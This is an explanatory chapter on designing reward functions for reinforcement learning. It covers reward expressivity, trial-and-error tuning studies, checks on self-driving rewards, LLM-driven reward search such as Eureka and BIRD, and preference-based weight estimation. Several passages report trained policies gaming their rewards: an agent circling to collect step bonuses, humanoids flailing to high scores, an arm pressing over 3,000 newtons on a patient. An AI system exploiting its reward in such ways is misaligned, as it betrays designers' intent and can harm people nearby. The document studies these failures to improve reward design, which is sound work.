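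This result depends on what "expressing a task" means. If it only means making one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that ignores the past and involves no chance. For example, a reward of 1 for following the route to A and back, and 0 for anything else, makes A alone the best plan. But the designer has to know which policy they want before writing such a reward. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because optimisers in complex tasks rarely find the best policy and the reward should still correctly rank the ones they do find.

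*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no Markovian reward captures some tasks, including some defined only by a set of acceptable policies, and gives efficient algorithms that detect them. Suppose a robot should turn left in one of two corridors and right in the other, but it doesn't matter which is which. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return, then left and right must be equally good in each corridor, so turning left in both, which is unacceptable, also earns the highest return.

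Giving the agent a memory helps with some of these failures. A firm that judges each day by the district with the lower total can give the van a record of what it has already collected and a single reward at the end of the day. Vamplew and colleagues note that withholding the reward until then makes learning harder. Memory does not help if the firm applies the same rule to yearly averages, because Skalse and Abate's theorem also covers agents with memory.

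*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise finds that no fixed reward can express a broad class of goals that includes limits on averages. The multiplier method avoids this problem by changing the reward from round to round. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by using a fixed reward anyway. In the van example with an average limit of 10 minutes, a van trained with a fixed weight of 0.8 goes to A and B every day and collects a prize of 9 instead of 10.5.

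## How people and language models design rewards by trial and error

Weighted sums, limits and priority orders all leave the designer with numbers to choose. Most designers choose them by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy with it, watch what the policy does, revise the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

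A team working on the hospital robot might start with a penalty of 500 per collision and see the robot scrape past beds. With a penalty of 5,000, the robot never leaves the loading bay, so the team settles on 1,000 and adds a small bonus for progress. These numbers suit the learning program the team used, how long it trained and the corridors where they watched the robot, so the same reward may work badly with another program.

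### The same rewards under different learning programs

Booth and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to return to the water.

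Each reward in the experiment consists of four numbers, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true score counts the steps without hunger, so its numbers are [0, 0, 1, 1]. The researchers built other rewards from nine values between −1 and 1, dropped those that obviously favoured drinking forever, and kept 5,196. They trained agents ten times with each reward and ranked the rewards by the true score. Then they repeated the experiment with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates).

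The rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two settings put a pair of rewards in the same order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Luck in training probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Across 1,000 further runs with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

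Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared four algorithms on a smaller set of rewards, and only one of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau above 0.2. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN produced 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million, while A2C produced 107. This was the most extreme case among many, so some of the gap was luck, but it was still large in 30 new runs, at about 139,000 steps against 15,000.

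Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does better than another reward with the program used to tune it but worse across a wider range of programs. Overfitting also distorts research, because when a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then shows that a rival algorithm does worse under that reward, part of the lead may come from the tuning.

### Thirty experts and one small task

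In a second study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. More than half were doctoral students. Every participant received $40, and those with the ten best results received another $10. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards.

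The submitted rewards failed to encode the task in 53% of cases, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under the submitted reward spent more time hungry than the best policy under the true score. Only 17% failed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, so a designer who tested only layouts like these could easily miss the fault.

The study also found that 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who could be assessed had overfitted their rewards. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which it averaged 1,031.

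The criterion for overfitting was fairly easy to meet. An earlier reward had to beat the final one by 20,000 steps in a million with at least one of three algorithms, all run with standard settings instead of the participant's own. The 68% is therefore good evidence that the final rewards transferred badly, but weaker evidence that participants chose badly for their own programs.

### Why judging each step separately goes wrong

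Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each condition was. By this reasoning, being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, being both is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two conditions get values in between. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. One participant who reasoned condition by condition chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], but the policy that earns the most reward under those values is to stand at the water and drink forever.

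Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], shows how this happens. For simplicity, suppose a drink prevents thirst for exactly ten steps. The agent can make a round trip to the food or stay at the water for the same number of steps.

| Part of the trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eat until thirsty | 7 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
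| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 | 9 × −0.05 = −0.45 |
| Drink | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total for the trip** | **8.85** | **5.55** |
| **Total for staying at the water** | **14 × 0.5 = 7** | **20 × 0.5 = 10** |

The trip is worthwhile only when the food is close. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the real task, where this reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

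The fault is the gap of 0.55 between the two hungry conditions, which the true score treats alike. Compared with staying at the water, each step of eating gains 0.5 and each thirsty step on the way back loses 0.55. The long trip has one step of eating and nine thirsty steps. The positive number for being hungry is not the fault, because every run lasts 200 steps and subtracting 0.5 from all four numbers would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The best of the 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which gives both hungry conditions the same number.

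### Eight checks on driving rewards

Designers can find some of these faults by inspecting the reward before any training. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, but failing any of the last three is only a warning.

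| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward gives hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely offered a guarantee |
| Order of outcomes | A run that people agree is worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 failed |
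| Loopholes | Trained policies repeatedly do something unwanted that earns reward | One subtle case, none catastrophic |
| Missing objectives | An outcome that matters has no term | All 10 failed |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward until the policy improved | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

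For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine rewards, and seven gave the car that crashed the higher return. Under a reward that Jianyu Chen and colleagues wrote for a roundabout, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a little over 0.2 seconds of driving offsets the penalty. The car that crashes halfway gets a return of 601.5, compared with −50 for the parked car.

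Catastrophic loopholes may be absent because the designers worked by trial and error. If a car had driven in circles to collect reward, they would have noticed and changed the reward. A preference for crashing over staying parked is harder to notice, because a reasonably well-trained car seldom has to choose between the two.

### Turning a reward into an accepted crash rate

The third check uses indifference points, as in the calculation for late customers. One of the two rewards that passed the second check was the intersection reward by Isele and colleagues, with −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for a crossing. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a run ends after 20. The returns, without discounting, are

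- successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway across: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- waiting until the run ends: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If the car crosses safely with probability *p*, attempting the crossing and waiting have the same average return when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1

which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 16% of its crossings is better than one that never sets off.

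At the indifference point, the car makes about five successful crossings for each crash. The crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. For the strictest of the nine rewards, the indifference point is one collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared this rate with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States and found it was about 2,000 times as high. By the same estimate, the rate for the intersection reward is about 18,000 times as high.

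The comparison isn't exact, because the human figures cover all kinds of road and only collisions reported to the police, whereas the reward applies to a single intersection. But these differences could hardly explain a factor of 18,000. In addition, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

The same calculation can give the penalty needed for a chosen collision rate. The drunk teenager causes about one collision every 2,000 kilometres, or one per 100,000 crossings. Limiting collisions to this rate would require a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, because a successful crossing scores 1.8 more than waiting.

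A driving policy that still crashes often would never move under a strict crash penalty, which is an argument for a lenient one. Knox and colleagues reply that leniency belongs in the training method and that the true reward should stay strict. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

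### From human designers to Eureka

Researchers have long tried to automate this trial and error. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto separated the reward an agent learns from and the score its designer uses to judge the result. They then tested many rewards to find the one whose agent scored best. Later methods searched faster, but they either needed many training runs or could adjust only the terms a person had already chosen.

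Language models can write new terms, because they can read a description of the task and program a reward for it. The best-known method of this kind is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) breaks it down into a loop:

1. A language model reads the task description and information about the simulator, but not the reward supplied with it, and writes a batch of candidate rewards as computer code.
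2. A learning program trains a policy with each candidate.
3. The system scores each policy on the task and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The language model receives this reward, with a record of how its terms changed during training, and writes the next batch.

One run of Eureka shows why the training step is necessary. The language model wrote eight rewards for making a simulated robot arm press a button. All eight passed the check for programming errors, but the policy trained with the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

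Later methods changed individual steps of the loop. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and uses human preferences to compare policies. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a candidate reward gives recorded successes a higher return than recorded failures. RDA has no access to the task score, so it uses a vision-language model to estimate the robot's progress from still images of each run.

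In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Eureka can get stuck because it continues only from the best reward so far. Their method stores all earlier rewards in a tree and can return to a weaker one that looks promising. From there, the language model can change a term, adjust the weights, borrow from a high-scoring reward, or write a deliberately different reward. They report better results than earlier methods across 17 control tasks.

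According to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), language models are better at proposing reward terms than at tuning numbers. In the paper's method, the language model chooses the terms and a numerical optimiser sets their weights, using the results of earlier training runs to decide which values to try next. The method drops duplicate candidates before training. It uses more training runs on terms that the language model rarely proposes, because these may be mistakes or useful new ideas.

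### What the BIRD benchmark found

Each of these methods came with its own code, tasks and training budget, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark from October 2026 that implements 14 of the methods in one framework. The paper compares six of them under equal training budgets. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

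Later rounds of the loop also helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, tuning the weights with a numerical optimiser, as Yang and colleagues do, would let the language model look for better terms instead.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own. Only four clearly helped:

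- keeping the policy from the point in training when it earned the most reward, instead of the final one
- giving the language model a summary of the training results
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its own work

One search started from RDA and changed one choice at a time, testing 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method and a variant ranked in the top two across all 21 tasks, even when the tasks used for development were excluded. A short search over simple options therefore did better than the more elaborate methods in the comparison.

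A high score did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each policy completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward.

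In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The rating study had only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. Their ratings of completion agreed well (a correlation of 0.83), but their ratings of naturalness agreed less (0.54). But for the humanoid, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other raters would probably have rated those policies similarly. The study is weaker evidence about the robot-arm tasks, where the raters were often unsure what natural movement would look like.

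### A robot in a crowd

Automated design has also produced better rewards for robot navigation. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre square among up to 20 people. Fully training one policy took ten million steps, so they filtered the candidate rewards in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model evolved eight rewards over ten generations without training any policies. The system checked whether each reward ranked recorded runs in the same order as a simple rule that put success first, then progress, then collisions. In the second stage, the system trained small policies for 8,000 steps each, and the language model revised the rewards after seeing the results. Only the third stage used full training, for three rounds.

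The table gives the results when people could change direction unexpectedly. The robots had the same network design and training, and differed only in their rewards. Intrusion is the share of time the robot spent in places that people were about to enter.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% | 4.18 |
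| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 3.26% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 2.53% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% | 7.71 |

EvoNav's reward led to over 40% fewer collisions than the reward written by people, while Eureka's led to more. But all three automated methods produced robots that intruded far more on people's paths. When people's movements were more predictable, EvoNav's success rate rose only from 94.03% to 95.61%, while intrusion nearly tripled, from 3.06 to 8.89.

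Zhao and colleagues treat intrusion as a secondary measure, and EvoNav is the best of the four by their main measures. A hospital might choose differently, because patients on crutches would not want a robot that keeps cutting across their path, even if it rarely hits anyone. The simulated people also ignored the robot, so we can't tell from the experiment whether real people would stop, swerve or complain.

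### When automated design fails

Whether a language model's reward helps depends strongly on the task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in small grid worlds where the agent normally receives a reward only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions. Before each revision, the system briefly trained an agent and sent the language model the results with automatic warnings. The table gives success rates after full training for five of the nine grid tasks.

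| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal (DoorKey) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key along a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
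| Move a ball, fetch a key, open a door, take a box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The extra rewards helped most in the first two tasks, which have clear intermediate steps that an untrained agent seldom completes by accident. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent could already learn from the original reward, and the extra rewards made it do worse. None of the rewards worked in the last task.

Wang and colleagues call one common fault reward flooding. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. The language model made the same kind of mistake as the participants in Hungry Thirsty. A step forward is usually better than standing still, but under this reward the agent could earn a whole point by walking fifty steps in a circle.

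The automatic warnings also caused problems. One warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This rule is sensible for tasks with a clear goal, but simulated running and hopping have no moment of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero while the reward was high. It issued the warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. In the hopping task, agents trained with the revised rewards averaged 525 points, while agents trained on the simulator's usual reward for the same total number of episodes averaged 882.

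Better instructions may explain much of the gain even in the tasks where revision seemed to help. When Haiku received a full description of the simulator and a list of common faults from the start, its success rate on DoorKey after one attempt rose from 58.3% to 79.2%. Wang and colleagues compared one attempt with revision under identical instructions, using three language models and two tasks. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The most promising case was Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%.

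Trying several rewards also worked well. On DoorKey, writing three rewards independently and keeping the best gave a success rate of 92.3%. In a separate analysis of that task, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, and luck in training accounted for almost none. In the hopping task, the choice of reward accounted for only about 7%, so a better reward would have helped much less. All these figures come from a single learning algorithm, and the rankings in Hungry Thirsty suggest they could change with another.

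### When observed behaviour should change the reward

The best argument for trial and error is that behaviour can reveal objectives nobody had written down. The hospital's staff may not think of noise until the robot rattles past a ward at night. A designer who then left the reward unchanged would be using a description of the task that everyone now knows is wrong.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer changes the reward only to match a new understanding of which outcomes matter. They also accept it for shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task. They object when a designer changes the definition of the task just because one program learns it badly.

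For the hospital robot, a penalty for noise at night belongs in the true reward, while a larger bonus for progress, added because the robot learns slowly, belongs in the shaping reward. In doubtful cases, the designer can ask whether the change would still be needed with a perfect optimiser. A perfect optimiser would still wake the patients if the reward ignored noise, but it wouldn't need a bonus to find the ward.

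Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning program. The team can then tune the second version freely and use the first to compare policies and algorithms. Such a comparison would have shown the participant that their final reward did much worse with DDQN than an earlier one.

Automating the loop makes it easier to overlook a missing objective, because the system ranks every candidate by a score that someone fixed in advance. If the score does not measure how hard the robot presses on a patient's arm, more rounds of search will not correct that omission. The BIRD researchers found some of their mistakes only by watching the recordings. Some task descriptions were inaccurate, and some camera angles hid the outcome that the model was supposed to assess from the images.

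## Inferring the intended weights from comparisons and from a draft reward

In trial and error, designers pick the weights first and judge them later by the trained policy. Comparing two outcomes is usually easier. A dispatcher who can't say how much prize a minute of driving is worth may still know which of two tours is better. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) use such choices to estimate the weights in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*. A reward that someone has already written and tried is also evidence of the intended weights.

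### What one comparison rules out

A choice between two plans shows which side of their switching point the weight is on. In the three-customer example with hard windows, a dispatcher who prefers serving A and B to serving C must have a travel weight *w* above 0.75. If the dispatcher also prefers serving A and B to leaving the van at the depot, *w* must be below 1.125.

With more reward terms, each answer works in the same way. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the differences between the better and the worse tour on each term, the answer requires

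*w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + … + *w*ₙΔₙ ≥ 0

The weights consistent with a comparison lie on one side of a flat surface through the point where all weights are zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a comparison as a cut that removes half of the possible rewards. The first cut removes exactly half if the weights can be positive or negative, but later cuts can remove more or less than half of what is left.

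Asking the dispatcher to compare serving A and B with serving B alone would reveal nothing about the weight on prize, because serving both is better at every positive weight. A good question divides the range of remaining weights in half. If *w* lies between 0 and 2, asking whether 10 more units of prize are worth 10 more minutes of driving splits the range at 1. Ten questions that each halve the range would reduce its width from 2 to about 0.002.

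### From objectives to weights

The framework that Shi and Knox published in August 2026 uses such questions as the last of three steps. In the first, the designer asks why each objective matters and finds measurable outcomes for the basic ones. If an objective has no measurable outcome, the designer breaks it into smaller objectives. If an outcome can't be observed during training, the designer can replace it with one of its causes. If the machine could game a measure, the designer adds others that are hard to satisfy together without doing what people want.

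The second step uses a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant outcomes. An outcome is covered if the reward includes it or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose a delivery firm cares about fuel use and tyre wear. Distance and idling time determine fuel use, and distance alone determines tyre wear. Measuring distance costs 1, idling time 3, fuel use 2 and tyre wear 5. Measuring distance and fuel use covers both outcomes for 3, while distance and idling time would cost 4, and fuel use and tyre wear 7. Shi and Knox show that finding the cheapest such set is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem, which computers can solve quickly.

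This step relies on a correct diagram. If heavy loads also wear out tyres but the diagram omits that arrow, the reward will miss part of the wear. It also matters how the effect grows with the cause. Crash damage grows faster than speed, so a weight on speed cannot fully replace a measure of damage.

In the third step, the procedure builds pairs of imaginary outcomes and asks which is better. It chooses each pair so that the cut passes through a central point of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to

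*n* log(*nR*/ε)

where *n* is the number of reward terms, *R* is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With five terms, a starting size of 1 and an error of 0.01, this expression is about 45 (with logarithms to base 2). For an error of 0.001 it is about 61, so ten times the precision takes only about a third more questions. The actual number could be several times higher, because the bound leaves out a constant factor.

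Shi and Knox assume that the true reward is a weighted sum and that every answer agrees with it. They report no experiments with people or in simulation.

They count it as an advantage that the recorded answers can never contradict one another, since each cut leaves some weights on both sides. But this also hides mistakes. Suppose the true weight is 0.4 and the dispatcher answers the first question wrongly, so the procedure keeps the range from 1 to 2. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate can only fall towards 1, where it settles. A designer who sees all the later answers move the estimate in the same direction should repeat an early question, which the procedure never does.

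Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a similar idea in simulation on three tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. One language model played a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they chose a small set of reward terms and a plausible range for each. The method then drew imaginary outcomes from these ranges and compared pairs that differed in at most two terms.

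The resulting rewards ranked recorded runs more like the true reward did than rewards written directly by a language model. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often didn't improve the reward it wrote. The answers came from the true reward or from a language model, so the experiment didn't test how well people can judge imaginary outcomes.

### When answers conflict

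People contradict themselves. Suppose the dispatcher prefers A and B to C, which requires a weight above 0.75, and on another day accepts 10 extra minutes for 7 extra units of prize, which requires a weight below 0.7. No weight fits both answers, so methods based on exact cuts have no weights left, as Defresne and colleagues point out.

Their remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing tour X over tour Y is

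1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of X − score of Y))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when X leads by 1 point, and 95% when it leads by 3. The method then finds the weights that make all the answers together most likely. For the dispatcher's two answers, the best weight is about 0.6. This weight is consistent with the second answer and implies that the first was a mistake between two tours only 0.6 points apart.

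Defresne and colleagues tested the method on configuring computers and on routing with prizes. They compute a large pool of tours in advance so that the user does not have to wait for a solver. They then score these tours under several estimates of the weights, and favour tours whose scores are high or differ between estimates. The method needed fewer questions than earlier methods of the same type and produced better solutions.

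In *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020) instead keep a probability for every possible set of weights and revise it after each answer. A wrong answer makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out. Both approaches work best when people make most of their mistakes on comparisons between nearly equal options. A dispatcher who misreads the screen can get an easy question wrong, and that answer can shift the estimate a long way.

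### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Comparisons can also be used to check a reward before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient**, which measures how well a reward ranks trajectories as a person does. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of policies that produce a mixture of trajectories, and the coefficient is

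(*a* − *b*) / √((*a* + *b* + *x*)(*a* + *b* + *y*))

Here *a* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and *b* is the number they rank in opposite orders. Pairs that tie only under the reward count towards *x*, and pairs that tie only for the person count towards *y*. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Knox's lecture example has four options, which are arriving, staying parked, crashing, and a policy that crashes one time in ten and otherwise arrives. If a crash scores −50, the reward puts that policy above staying parked, while most passengers would rather stay parked. The reward's order matches the passengers' on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a crash scores −90, the policy ties with staying parked and the coefficient is 0.91. At −100, all six pairs match and the coefficient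 is 1.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the runs in each pair start under the same conditions.

However, the coefficient counts every disagreement equally. A reward that ranked staying parked above arriving, but ranked every other pair correctly, would keep the car from ever leaving, yet it would score 0.67, the same as the reward that penalises crashes far too lightly. The designer therefore has to check which pairs the reward ranks wrongly. The coefficient also does not cover behaviour that is missing from the comparisons, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of runs. In Hungry Thirsty, the grid task with food and water, scores based on 12 runs closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

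They gave 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning pairs of rewards for that task and asked them to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Each participant worked with and without the coefficient, and also with a plot comparing the two rankings.

| Information shown | Chose the better reward | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
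| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

The differences in choices and workload were statistically significant, but those in time were not. The times also leave out the work of ranking the runs. The study is good evidence that people can use the coefficient, but the expert's ranking came from the task's true score, so it doesn't test whether a real expert's ranking would be accurate enough.

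A harder test followed in January 2026. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change.

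Policies trained with the rewards of these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The six participants also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and results varied greatly within each group. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as it would if one participant's policy always landed on the pad and the other four never did. The coefficient saved little labour, since participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

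Muslimani and colleagues therefore also fitted the weights automatically, with a method they call Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth curve that an optimiser can use. The curve flattens out when a reward strongly disagrees with an answer, so an answer that no weights can fit has little effect on the weights chosen. They prove that, in the limit of a very steep curve and under certain other conditions, wrong answers don't change which reward is best if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

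On Lunar Lander, the weights fitted by Soft-TAC led to successful landings in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual method, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model. The difference was not significant. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers fitted one weight, for progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons that favoured faster laps. The usual method set this weight at 0.5, and Soft-TAC set it at 7.0. Comparisons that no value of the weight could fit kept the usual method's estimate low. Average lap times were 277.7 seconds with the usual method's weight and 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC's.

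### A draft reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward, tries it and is satisfied also reveals something about the intended weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed **Inverse Reward Design** in 2017 for cases like the robot and the lava. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

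Let *d* be the draft weights, *w* the true weights and *M* the environment in which the designer tested the draft. Let φ(*d*) be the average total of each reward term when the robot follows the draft in *M*. The probability that the designer writes *d* is then

P(*d* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w*·φ(*d*))

where *w*·φ(*d*) is the true value of the resulting behaviour. The number β represents the designer's skill. At 0 the designer picks drafts at random, and at high values almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

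P(*w* | *d*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ(*d*)) / *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of the weights *w* before seeing the draft. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ(*d*′)) over every draft *d*′ the designer could have written. Without dividing by *Z*(*w*), weights that give a high value to all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer tries a travel weight of 1 in the town with customers A, B and C. The van serves A and B, and the designer is satisfied. For simplicity, suppose the only other drafts were 0.5, which sends the van to C, and 1.5, which leaves it at the depot. The table gives the probability of each of four possible true weights, all equally likely beforehand.

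| True weight | Best plan | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 19.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | A, B | 42.2% | 53.1% |
| 1.1 | A, B | 35.0% | 46.9% |
| 1.5 | Stay at the depot | 3.4% | under 0.1% |

If the designer is skilled, the draft is strong evidence that the true weight lies between 0.75 and 1.125, but very weak evidence about where in that range it lies, because a draft of 0.8 would have produced the same tour and the same table. The test in that town therefore doesn't justify a robot treating the weight as exactly 1.

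### What the robot should do in a new town

Now the van moves to a town where the only possible tour takes 10 minutes and earns a prize of 10. The tour scores 10 − 10*w*, and staying at the depot scores 0. The two options tie at the draft weight of 1. At a weight of 0.9 the tour scores 1, and at 1.1 it scores −1.

The robot should ask the dispatcher before it sets out. The answer shows whether the weight is below 1 (yes) or above 1 (no), which is enough to decide what to do on this tour and narrows the range of possible weights for others. If all weights from 0.75 to 1.125 are equally likely, asking first raises the expected score from 0.625 to 0.833. That gain is small for a single day, but the same answer applies every day the van works in that town.

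If nobody is available to answer, the robot needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. If it maximises the average score, it uses the average weight, about 0.94, and makes the tour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this ignores how uncertain the weight is. Their robot instead samples many plausible weights and picks the behaviour with the best worst-case score. The tour scores −1.25 at a weight of 1.125, so under this rule the van stays at the depot.

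However, this result depends on what the scores are measured against. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference plan from both options does not affect the choice when the weight is known, but it can reverse a worst-case choice.

| Reference plan | Tour, worst case | Staying, worst case | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the depot | −1.25 | 0 | Stay |
| The new tour | 0 | −2.5 | Go |
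| Serving A and B in the first town | −1.25 | −3 | Go |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several references. In their tests, the best reference was average behaviour in the training environment, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. Using the starting situation as the reference makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. For a delivery van, going out is a reasonable default, because an unwanted tour loses at most 1.25 points, while an unwanted day at the depot can lose up to 2.5. Staying put is the better default when the unfamiliar option could destroy the robot or injure someone.

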